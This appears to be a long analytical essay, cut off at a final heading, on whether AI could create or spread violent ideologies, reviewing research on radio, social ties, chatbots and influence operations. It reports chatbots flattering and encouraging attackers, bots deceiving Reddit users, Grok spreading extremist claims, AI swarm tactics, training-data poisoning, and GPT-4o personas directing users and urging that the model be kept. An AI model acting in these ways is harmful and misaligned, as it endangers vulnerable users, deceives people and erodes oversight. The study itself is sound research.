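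Social ties can help violent movements as well as peaceful ones. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) compared the number of clubs per resident in 229 German towns and cities with how quickly people there joined the Nazi Party. Most of the clubs, which included choirs and bowling clubs, were not political. Where the number of clubs per resident was one standard deviation higher, people joined the party at least 15% faster.

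A prosperous or nationalistic town might have had both more clubs and more Nazis, so the researchers controlled for differences such as religion and social class. They also used the strength of singing and gymnastics associations in the 1860s, long before the party existed, to predict how many clubs a town would have later. This rules out Nazis having founded the clubs, but sociable towns may still have differed in some other lasting way. In German states with more stable governments, people in towns with more clubs did not join the party any faster. Clubs seem to have spread a movement that was already growing, and members presumably heard its messages there. The study therefore shows that networks mattered, but it does not show that messages were unimportant.

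### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority in about a hundred days. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to attack them. Many accounts treat its broadcasts as a main cause of the genocide.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) tried to measure how much violence the station caused. It compared Rwandan villages in the same district, at the same altitude and the same distance from a transmitter, some of which had poor reception because a hill stood in the way. This was meant to avoid a bias in comparing all villages with and without reception, since the station's founders may have put the transmitters where they expected support. If the hills affected the killing only through reception, differences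 in violence between the matched villages must come from the radio.

He calculated signal strength for squares of land 90 metres across and compared 1,065 villages, using roughly this equation:

log(people prosecuted) = β × share of village with reception + location and terrain + error

Here β measures the effect of the broadcasts. The number of people prosecuted after the genocide is a proxy for the number who took part. Courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly by local militias, and about 432,000 for violence they committed as individuals.

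Full reception raised the number of people prosecuted by 62–69% compared with no reception. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 participants, 10% of the national total, to the station. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state broadcaster, had no detectable effect, so access to a radio signal alone does not explain the result.

Much of the effect reached people through others. The broadcasts drew in about 6,000 militia members in villages with reception and about 16,000 more in neighbouring villages. They had no such indirect effect on people who killed outside organised groups. This fits interviews in which perpetrators described local leaders, some of them moved by the radio, going out to recruit others.

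The method can fail if courts prosecuted fewer people where more witnesses had died, or more people where survivors were better informed. Yanagizawa-Drott checked this against a household survey and found more deaths where reception was better, though the survey did not record which deaths were due to the genocide. People who could receive the signal also did not necessarily listen, and only about a third of households owned a radio. Critics argue that reception is a reliable stand-in for listening only if researchers know a population's habits well. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, highlighted an article questioning whether RTLM contributed meaningfully to the genocide.

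The political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular account in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). A shorter version, *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, sets out his evidence. The places where violence began earliest did not match any of four plausible maps of the station's range. Most of the killing took place in April, but the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. In a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, none named radio as the main reason for taking part. When asked directly, 15% of those who answered said radio had led them to join attacks. Most said that officials, local leaders or groups of violent men had recruited them in person.

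This evidence has weaknesses too. Few recordings survive from the first month, and convicted killers may misremember or lie. For one of the maps, Straus relied on court testimony that the station's mountain transmitter was weaker than the one in the capital, Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott used data from the Rwandan broadcasting agency, according to which the mountain transmitter was ten times as powerful as the one in Kigali.

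The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Straus rejects the idea that radio was the main cause, but thinks it strengthened the hardliners and mobilised some of the most violent perpetrators. That is compatible with an estimate of 10%. His survey would miss much of radio's indirect effect, because a man whose neighbour recruited him would name the neighbour, even if the neighbour had acted because of the radio. Yanagizawa-Drott's method would miss any effect the station had on all villages equally, for example by helping extremists hold on to power in the capital.

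The estimate also doesn't show how the same broadcasts would have worked in peacetime. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* pointed out that an early version of the study could not refute Straus's view that the messages mattered only in a wider context of violence. RTLM also told listeners that the government would not punish killing and that people who refused to take part might become targets themselves. Militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Some listeners may therefore have joined in without believing anything new about Tutsis.

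### Germany on the radio and on Facebook

Radio's effect on support for the Nazis reversed when they took control of German broadcasts. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) used calculated signal strength to compare places with better and worse reception across the country. Before 1933, the democratic government controlled political news on the radio, and Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis took over the broadcasts, and within weeks radio was helping them in the last competitive election. It later helped them recruit party members.

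The reversal is strong evidence that the content of the broadcasts mattered, because the message changed while the transmitters stayed in place. If towns with good reception had simply been more hostile to the Nazis, they should have stayed hostile. But much else changed in early 1933, which weakens this evidence. The Nazis now controlled the police and could arrest their opponents, and this may have affected towns near transmitters differently from remote ones.

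Once the dictatorship was in place, antisemitic broadcasts increased attacks on Jews and denunciations of them to the authorities, most of all in places with a long history of antisemitism. Where antisemitism had historically been low, the broadcasts reduced both. This fits Mercier's account of propaganda.

Unlike radio, social media let users reply and organise. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany, from vandalism to arson and assault, during and after the arrival of large numbers of asylum seekers in 2015. They tracked posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany, a far-right party. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks rose more in towns where more people used the page than in otherwise similar towns where fewer did.

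News of a crime by a refugee could explain that pattern by prompting both angry posts and attacks, especially in towns with many far-right supporters. So Müller and Schwarz looked at weeks when Facebook or local internet service failed, and found that the link between posts and attacks largely disappeared. Since technical faults should be unrelated to local feelings about refugees, this suggests that Facebook helped turn anger into violence.

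But an outage not only cuts off propaganda, it also stops people from seeing that their friends agree, joining a local group or arranging to meet. The study is therefore good evidence that the platform mattered, but weak evidence about which part of it did. Major outages are also infrequent, so the test rests on a limited number of weeks.

### Messages need an audience and an organisation

The studies of social ties and of messages are more compatible than the usual debate suggests. Friends recruited people who had already heard of the cause, and broadcasts led to violence where listeners had friends, militias or officials to join. German radio was effective only where the audience was already antisemitic. In Rwanda, the hardliners controlled militias even in individual villages, and there are signs that militia violence rose sharply only once most of a village could receive the station.

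A broadcast can achieve this partly because it is public. Someone who hears a call to violence on a popular station knows that the neighbours have probably heard it too, and may expect them to act. In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) call for more attention to people's perceptions of mass opinion, which can encourage or discourage political violence. Someone talking privately with a chatbot gets no such information, so a million people could receive the same call to violence on the same evening without any of them knowing about the others.

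An AI-made doctrine would therefore be most dangerous if it were adopted by an organisation that already has armed members, or if it spread in a place where people are already close to fighting. In those cases, a small push like those that worked in the petition experiments might be enough to start violence. In a stable country, the doctrine's followers would have to build their own organisation, which most new movements fail to do.

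The Rwandan estimate also suggests that a message can cause tens of thousands of deaths without being the main cause of a genocide. By that estimate, a radio station that said the killing had official approval, during a war and with militias in most villages, accounted for about a tenth of the participants. If deaths were proportional to participants, that would be at least 50,000 deaths, well into the range of severe harm. The assumption is doubtful because militias did most of the killing, and some killed far more people than others.

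### Whether a chatbot can take the place of a friend

A chatbot can imitate social ties if they matter because they supply affection and approval. It answers at any hour, remembers what its user has told it and rarely responds impatiently. The converts Lofland and Stark studied tended to have few outside friends who objected, and a lonely person who talks mainly to a chatbot is in a similar position. Someone who confides a violent plan to a friend also risks horrifying the friend, and an agreeable chatbot may remove that check.

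Friends also provide things that are harder for a chatbot to imitate. McAdam's volunteers knew people who would travel to Mississippi with them. A militia member in Rwanda was safer in a group, and one who tried to withdraw might have had to face the other members. A chatbot cannot share a person's danger, and a person who disappoints a chatbot does not lose standing among neighbours. A chatbot is also only one contact, and one contact had less influence than several in Centola's experiment.

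This suggests that chatbots would be better at encouraging lone attackers than at building movements. McCauley and Moskalenko describe two kinds of lone attacker. Some are isolated people with a grievance and often depression or another mental illness, like many school shooters. Others have normal social lives but feel such strong sympathy for victims of an injustice that they think they must act. A chatbot companion seems most likely to influence the isolated kind, who have nobody else to talk to and are also the least likely to recruit anyone.

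Lone attackers often need more than motivation. Humam al-Balawi, who carried out a suicide bombing at a CIA base in Afghanistan, had called for jihad online for months but did not act until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan as an agent. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that means and opportunity may be a better explanation than motivation for why so few people with radical opinions act. A chatbot could affect an attack by encouraging it or by giving practical help, and the known cases of each look quite different.

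### Attacks that a chatbot encouraged

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told police he had come to kill the Queen. He wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British-led troops killed hundreds of Indians. The court heard that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual, with a chatbot companion he created on the app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and later called his plan wise. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

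The chatbot encouraged Chail, but it did not give him the idea. Before he created the companion that December, he had already applied for jobs in the armed forces and police to get close to the royal family. The judge also accepted that he had become psychotic. A human friend might have talked him out of it or called the police, so the chatbot's approval may still have made a difference, but nobody can tell whether he would have gone to Windsor without that approval.

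In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself at their home in Connecticut. The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions, including a belief that his mother was plotting against him, and had assured him that he was sane. His delusions concerned his own life and gave nobody else a reason to kill.

The closest case to an AI-made ideology is that of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* recounts his family's allegations in a lawsuit against Google. Gavalas began using the company's chatbot Gemini for ordinary tasks in August 2025. After he switched to its voice mode, it told him that it was conscious and in love with him, and that federal agents were watching him to hide evidence of conscious AI. On 29 September it sent him to Miami International Airport to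 destroy any witnesses and a truck supposedly carrying a humanoid robot. No truck came, and he attacked nobody. According to the lawsuit, Gemini then encouraged him to kill himself, and he did.

Google said that the conversations were part of a long role-play and that its models are not perfect. The New Republic treats the case as evidence that chatbots can start radicalisation as well as assist it. If the family's account is accurate, this case is stronger evidence than the Windsor case, because Gavalas apparently had no violent plan until the chatbot supplied one. It would also show that a chatbot can get someone to take a dangerous step without a human group. But the lawsuit contains only one side's selection from the conversations, and there is no sign that Gavalas converted anyone else. His mission depended on details that Gemini had invented for him, so it would have been hard to pass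 on.

### Attacks in which a chatbot gave practical help

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, shooting himself inside it before the explosion. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI said the chatbot had given only publicly available information and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. He left notes about his political grievances and the trauma of war, and nothing police released suggested that ChatGPT had given him a motive.

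In May 2025, Guy Bartkus died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four people. He opposed bringing new human beings into the world, a view he shared with others online. An FBI affidavit stated that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives, but his ideology came from other people. The affidavit also alleged that Daniel Park, who held similar views, had sent him materials for the bomb and spent about two weeks at his home earlier that year.

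An attacker's use of a chatbot does not prove that the chatbot encouraged the attack or made it easier. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned an account belonging to the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. It had banned the account months earlier for violent content but had not told the police at the time. The ban shows that the company had noticed a warning sign, but not that ChatGPT had either effect.

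There is evidence or a detailed allegation that a chatbot encouraged or helped five attackers, who killed one other person between them. Such cases are a poor basis for estimating how often chatbots contribute to violence. Police and journalists now search attackers' chat histories, and chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so some attackers will be people who used one for almost everything. Nobody counts the people whom a chatbot talked out of violence. Livelsberger and Bartkus might also have found much the same information through ordinary web searches.

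Encouragement and practical help also carry different risks. A chatbot that encourages violence can increase the number of people who try to kill, but most of them will be isolated and poorly equipped. One that gives expert help can make each attempt deadlier, whether or not the attacker's beliefs came from AI. It can also replace a skilled accomplice, which leaves fewer people who might lose their nerve or go to the police.

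## Whether an AI-made belief could reach enough people

A language model can write a thousand sermons in an hour, but people have no more time to read them than before. Even a very persuasive doctrine has no effect on people who never look at it. Mercier thought that limited attention would keep AI propaganda weak, and researchers have since estimated how much it costs to get people's attention.

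### Five cents for the argument, $3.63 for the listener

Outside a paid experiment, the number of people a chatbot persuades depends on three quantities:

people persuaded = people who see an invitation × share who engage × share of those who change their minds

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated all three. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages, or 0.88%. In a separate experiment, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Five weeks after the conversation, support for the policy was still about 5 percentage points higher. If 130 million Americans saw the advertisement, the result would be roughly

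130,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.05 ≈ 57,000 people

A chatbot twice as persuasive would win over 114,000 people. But if half of those who saw the invitation talked to the original chatbot, it would win over more than 3 million.

The table shows what it cost to get one person's attention and, after dividing by the effect, to persuade one person.

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect, in points | Cost per person persuaded |
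|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The calculation that makes chatbots look cheaper than videos uses assumptions that favour chatbots. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in an experiment would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest, 1%, and assumes that the chatbot keeps its full effect. At 14%, the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded. A video is also much easier to show to more people. The survey panel had only about 110,000 active members in the United States, whereas a month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million viewers.

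Newer models would probably persuade more people per conversation. Cheaper models would barely lower the cost, because computing accounted for only 5 cents of the $3.68 and the rest paid for people's attention. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) also caution in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* that few people may be willing to have long political conversations outside a study.

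If a belief spreads by itself, its founder has to buy attention only to win the first followers. Suppose converting someone to a violent doctrine costs $7,400, or 100 times as much as changing someone's view on college fees. The first 1,000 followers would then cost $7.4 million, which is too much for most lone fanatics but a small sum for a government. A founder without that money would need to get attention for free.

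### A crowd that does not exist

One way to reach people is to fill existing online communities with fake members. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes how AI could make this far more effective. It defines a *malicious AI swarm* as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories and pursue a shared goal with little human supervision. The accounts vary what they write, adapt to people's reactions and can work across several platforms. Older bot networks mostly repeat the same messages on a schedule, which makes them easier to detect.

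The swarm would first map a social network to find receptive communities, then join them with characters who use the local slang and share the members' concerns. Several of these characters would introduce the same claim in different places and endorse one another's posts. Real members would see apparently unrelated people agreeing and conclude that the view was common. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to those of their peers more than to evidence, so some members would adopt the claim and repeat it.

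People reasonably trust ten independent witnesses more than one, but ten accounts run by one operator provide no more evidence than a single account. Unlike one chatbot, a swarm could also provide reinforcement from several contacts, much as the anonymous buddies did in Centola's experiment. But it could not attend a meeting or share the risk of arrest, as a friend could.

All this is still mostly a forecast. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale (*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*). They expect teams of humans and AI to come first. Anthropic has described an early example, a business that used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts for paying clients. Claude decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post.

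### Most exposed campaigns found almost no audience

AI companies publish reports on the propagandists they ban, which show how much attention the campaigns got. OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform, to 6. A campaign scores 6 if it leads to a policy change or other concrete action, or if it calls for violence. Most campaigns score 1 or 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). The table lists six campaigns that OpenAI exposed in 2026.

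| Campaign | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese accounts attacking US technology policy and tariffs | 1 | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| Rybar, a Russian propaganda network | 3 | Between 57 and more than 150,000 views for posts from one batch |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | 4 | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post, but some articles in regional news outlets |
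| Russian commentary for African news sites | 4 | 53 articles under the name of an apparently invented scholar |
| Iranian fake journalists | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, with few reactions |
| Russian-run think tank in Latin America | 5 | Fact-checks and official denials |

In one case among the Rybar posts, a user asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single prompt, and six accounts on X published one each. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the most successful post came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and the least successful from one with 827. This is close to a controlled experiment because the same model wrote all the posts at the same time, so the size of each account's existing audience probably explains most of the difference in their success.

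Money and staff did not guarantee an audience either. A ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked the chatbot to edit reports describing an operation with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. But when OpenAI looked for the operation's campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, it found videos with no more than four views and a cartoon with 108. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts within days. Much of the alleged work against Chinese dissidents was more direct, such as impersonating US immigration officials to frighten one of them.

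The Argentine campaign came closest to promoting an ideology. It defended Konstantin Rudnev, whom Argentine police had arrested in 2025 and *Rolling Stone* had described as the founder of a disturbing cult. Some accounts also used ChatGPT to write invitations to women's groups, with references to shamanism and yoga. Press reports had described such activities as recruitment tactics for Rudnev's alleged cult, but OpenAI could not confirm what the invitations were for. A small sect that recruits in person may gain more from well-written invitations than from thousands of fake comments.

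The two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 spread further because they used audiences that others had already built. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that false stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than those spread by fake accounts. The Russian group ran a think tank whose Latin American employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording in which a water company employee seemed to announce that the government would soon cut off the water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. Such false news is more dangerous than an unread manifesto because it reaches frightened people when they might act.

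Even a rating of 5 measures only how far a story spread, not how many people believed it. The reports also cover only campaigns that somebody caught, and a successful swarm might have gone unnoticed. Companies see little of what people do with freely available models, which the Chinese operators also used. But a campaign that influenced many people would be hard to hide completely, since its effects would be visible even if nobody knew who ran it.

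An AI-made belief may spread differently where mass violence is more likely. In the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, only 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio is still the most widely used source of news in the African countries surveyed. This limits how many people a swarm could reach directly. However, Schroeder and colleagues point out in their study of Mali and Ethiopia that the people who are online include many journalists, politicians and religious leaders. If they repeated a false claim on the radio or in a sermon, listeners would have no way to tell that it came from a machine. In Rwanda, radio also drew many people into the violence who had not heard the broadcasts themselves.

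### Arguing with strangers on Reddit

A bot can easily find listeners by going where people have asked for an argument. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it, then award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. In some of them, the AI pretended to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

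The researchers tested three versions of the AI. One saw only the discussion, another also received guesses about the poster's age, sex, politics and other characteristics, and the third was trained on the forum's successful comments. According to their draft paper, the personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the trained model's 9%, compared with about 3% for ordinary human comments. Personal information added almost nothing, as in the British experiments on policy issues. The draft also stated that no user had said they suspected the comments came from an AI, although Reddit said its systems had detected many of the accounts.

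These rates can't be applied elsewhere. Members of this forum have agreed in advance to consider changing their minds, and many of the human commenters there make little effort to persuade. In four months, the accounts earned more than 100 deltas. The experiment is stronger evidence that an AI can pass as a trusted member of a community than that it can change the community's beliefs. Passing as a member would matter more on a forum where people already hate the same group, because a bot there would only have to encourage them.

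The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. They objected that nobody had consented, that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and that the bots had lied about traumatic experiences to people discussing sensitive subjects. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made the experiment impossible, that they had read each comment before posting it, and that society needed to know about the danger. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish the results, so other scientists have had little chance to check them.

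### What elections can and cannot test

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue in a 2025 essay, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, that easily produced content changes little because people have limited demand for false stories and get most of their news from a few familiar sources. Voters' choices depend heavily on party loyalty and their own circumstances, which a campaign message rarely overcomes. People who want to deceive have long managed with crude fakes, so better ones add less than one might expect.

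Earlier elections largely support doubts about the reach and influence of AI-made propaganda. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which people ran without generative AI. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. During the major elections of 2024, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified on politics and social issues. In one well-known case that year, a robocall imitated President Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire to save their vote for November. It reached an estimated 25,000 voters, according to *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). Biden easily won the state's primary two days later.

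Evidence from 2026 also suggests that fake accounts reach few people. Before the US midterm elections, Chinese operators posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, a complaint that many real voters shared. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how they used ChatGPT to write the posts and reports no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity. The main counterexample is the Latin American campaign, which relied more on paid staff and news coverage than on automated accounts. Any effect on votes in the midterms will take longer to measure, since the study of Twitter in 2016 did not appear until 2023.

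Elections are also an imperfect test for a dangerous ideology. Winning over one voter in 10,000 would rarely change a result, but persuading the same share of a large country to commit violence would be a disaster. Finding no effect on elections is therefore good evidence against mass conversion but much weaker evidence against the recruitment of a few extremists. Simon and Altay's argument about attention applies to both, since extremists also have to come across the message. The argument is weaker when the message comes from a source people already consult every day.

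### Changing what an assistant tells everyone

The owner of a popular assistant already has an audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users by March 2025. Developers give an assistant standing instructions, called a *system prompt*, before every conversation. An owner can change the assistant's default behaviour for every user within minutes by rewriting a few lines of this prompt. Further training can also change that behaviour in a less visible way.

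Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this influence differs from that of a newspaper or television channel. People watch the news and then do something else, but an assistant may help them all day with work, personal decisions and casual questions. A newspaper's rivals can point out a falsehood it prints, but nobody else sees a private conversation with an assistant.

Even if hidden persuasion shifted opinion by only 1 percentage point, as in Kalla's experiment, it would change the minds of a million people among 100 million users, compared with 57,000 for an advertisement shown to 130 million. But they would have changed their minds about an economic policy, which is far from joining a violent movement.

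The best-documented changes to a chatbot's defaults involve Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said an employee had added it without permission, and the company removed it.

On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The false idea that someone is deliberately exterminating white people has helped inspire killings. The gunman who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used the phrase in his manifesto. Users noticed Grok's replies within hours. xAI said that somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation, but didn't say who. It promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock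 monitoring, and began to publish Grok's system prompts.

These measures did not prevent a worse failure in July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI, an update active for 16 hours had made Grok imitate the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. The instructions had also told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. The company deleted posts, briefly stopped Grok's written replies and apologised. A Turkish court restricted access to some of Grok's content, and Poland said it would complain to the European Commission. Yet xAI released a new version of Grok the day after the posts, and within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. Users soon noticed that the new version sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, and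 xAI changed its instructions again.

The speed of discovery is reassuring, but Grok was an easy case because its replies were public and many were absurd. An instruction that slightly altered private answers to relevant questions would not produce such embarrassing screenshots. Researchers could still detect it by asking the same questions every week, but they would need to know which questions to ask. An owner in a free country therefore has to choose between a strong message that people will soon notice and a weak one that may achieve little.

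People other than an assistant's owners can also affect its answers. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Russian Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few humans visit. The network is probably aimed at the programs that collect text for training language models. A propagandist could use this method to reach an assistant's users without winning any followers, but the false stories would have to affect the model's answers despite the vast amount of other text in its training data.

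A government can avoid the owner's dilemma if it controls both the assistants and the people who might object. China's 2023 rules already require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and China blocks the main foreign chatbots. Elsewhere, governments could influence developers as customers. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues worry about the reverse in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, that governments which buy AI from a few developers will also adopt the developers' values.

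The closest precedent is the Nazi takeover of German radio in 1933. A state-controlled AI assistant could do more than a radio station, because it could answer each person's doubts and report doubters to the police. But a regime with that much control over AI would already control schools, television and the courts, so part of the harm would happen without AI.

Control of AI assistants affects this assessment more than fake accounts or covert bots do, because whoever controls an assistant doesn't need to win people's attention, which most propagandists so far have failed to do. Only a few companies and governments have that control. An individual who invents a violent ideology still has to find an audience.

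## Belief systems that chatbots have already started

In April 2025, Reddit users with no connection to one another began announcing that their chatbots had woken up. The chatbots wrote most of these posts, and recurring themes included spirals, hidden consciousness and the rights of AI. Nobody set out to design these beliefs, now known as spiralism. They are the best evidence so far on whether chatbots can start an ideology by accident, and on what its followers would do.

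### Reading Reddit by hand

The researcher Adele Lopez published the first detailed account, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, in September 2025. To learn what chatbots were doing with users who had lost touch with reality, she searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other websites. She did this by hand, in case an AI assistant distorted the results. Most of the users she found had not become psychotic, but they posted constantly on behalf of a *persona*, a character that the chatbot had taken on and that claimed to be self-aware.

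Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and only a few before April, when they suddenly multiplied. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which started the vast majority of them, had been available since May 2024, so its release can't explain the surge. Lopez suspects an update from 27 March. The late-April update that many people blamed, which made GPT-4o extremely flattering, came weeks after the surge began. OpenAI also released the feature that users often credited, which let ChatGPT remember past conversations, after the surge had begun, on 10 April. This argument rests only on dates, and several changes may have worked together.

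Other models could keep a persona going but rarely started one. Users moved their personas from ChatGPT to Gemini, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek, often because the chatbot suggested it. The people affected seemed especially likely to use psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, to have a mental illness or a brain injury, or to be interested in mysticism. They also included teenagers, grandmothers and successful software developers. These are Lopez's impressions, since there was no comparison group for measuring the risks.

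### From awakening to manifesto

Typically, a user reported in April that an AI had "awakened" during their conversations. By May the user had joined or returned to Reddit to introduce the persona. The introduction had a few lines from the user followed by a long manifesto from the chatbot. The two called themselves a "dyad" and signed their posts together. The user then stopped posting about their earlier interests.

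In June the persona began directing users to carry out projects. Some users shared prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, or saved a description of their own persona to revive it on another model. Others founded online communities, campaigned for AI rights or published long treatises, many of them in the hope that future models would learn from them. By July some users had stopped writing anything themselves and were copying messages between their own chatbot and someone else's. Moderators of ordinary forums quickly removed such posts, so the users often started their own forums.

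Probably few users went through every stage. Lopez arranged the stages by month partly to make the story easier to follow. Her post called the project "a very consistent development", but in CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up from March 2026, she estimated that about 30% of cases led to one.

The Spiral stood for the unity, self-awareness and growth of AI. Lopez wasn't sure whether the personas shared a doctrine or only similar themes. A few of them opposed spiralism, apparently because their users did. Gizmodo described members of the Discord and Reddit groups as having a kind of spiritual experience with their chatbots. Similar themes have appeared in conversations between copies of Anthropic's Claude, and NPR (2026) reported that AI agents on the social network Moltbook had formed their own religion.

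Spiralism told its followers mainly to spread the message and stand up for AI. But it had almost none of the three traits of fanaticism that Althaus and his co-authors describe. Users often added that they might be wrong or didn't fully understand the subject. The doctrine had no clear enemy, although some personas resented AI companies. Some also wrote plans for replacing human civilisation, which Lopez found very silly. In one coded exchange, two personas agreed on rules that put preserving life first and prohibited killing.

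### Ten thousand cases and few readers

The size of spiralism is usually put at about 10,000 cases in 2025, across Reddit, Substack, LinkedIn, Discord and X. Loupia (2026) wrote in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* that Lopez had counted them, but the figure is an estimate. In discussions of her 2025 post, Lopez said she had confirmed 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and 10,000. A case meant a user with such a persona, whether or not the user was deluded or harmed.

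Even 10,000 people would be a tiny share of chatbot users, about one in 80,000 of the 800 million weekly users that NPR (2026) reported for ChatGPT. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of mania or psychosis. ChatGPT may not have caused their symptoms, but the comparison suggests that spiralism is a small part of what vulnerable people discuss with chatbots.

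The posts reached few other people. Many spiralism accounts got little or no engagement, according to *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary that draws on Hayden Field's 2026 investigation for The Verge. Some followers seemed to be writing more for future language models than for people.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, and many users grieved as if a friend or partner had died. They campaigned for its return, which was the closest they came to acting together, and OpenAI responded by restoring it within days. An OpenAI employee remarked that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking him to bring it back. But plenty of people simply preferred GPT-4o to its replacement, so the campaign does not show how many of the campaigners were spiralists.

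OpenAI retired GPT-4o again in February 2026, and spiralist posts then dropped sharply, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), which also relied on The Verge. Punto Informatico's *Il caso dello spiralismo, la religione creata dall'AI* likewise linked the decline to the loss of GPT-4o and the newer models. About half of the accounts Lopez first recorded were still devoted to the subject. In March she had said about half had stopped since the previous August, so the most committed users seem to have continued without the model that converted them.

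Spiralism shrank without GPT-4o, which suggests that the model was producing most of the new cases and that Spiralism's reproduction number, the average number of people each adopter recruited, was well below 1. How the cases began can give a rough estimate of this number, because across all cases it equals the share of adopters recruited by other adopters. For example, if 2,500 of 10,000 cases began with a prompt that another user had shared, each adopter recruited an average of 0.25 people.

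Lopez wrote in 2026 that the personas usually appeared spontaneously, which would put the average below 0.5. But in the few transcripts she had found by September 2025, users had often started with a shared prompt. The true share is unknown and could differ in a later outbreak.

### Whether "parasitic" is the right word

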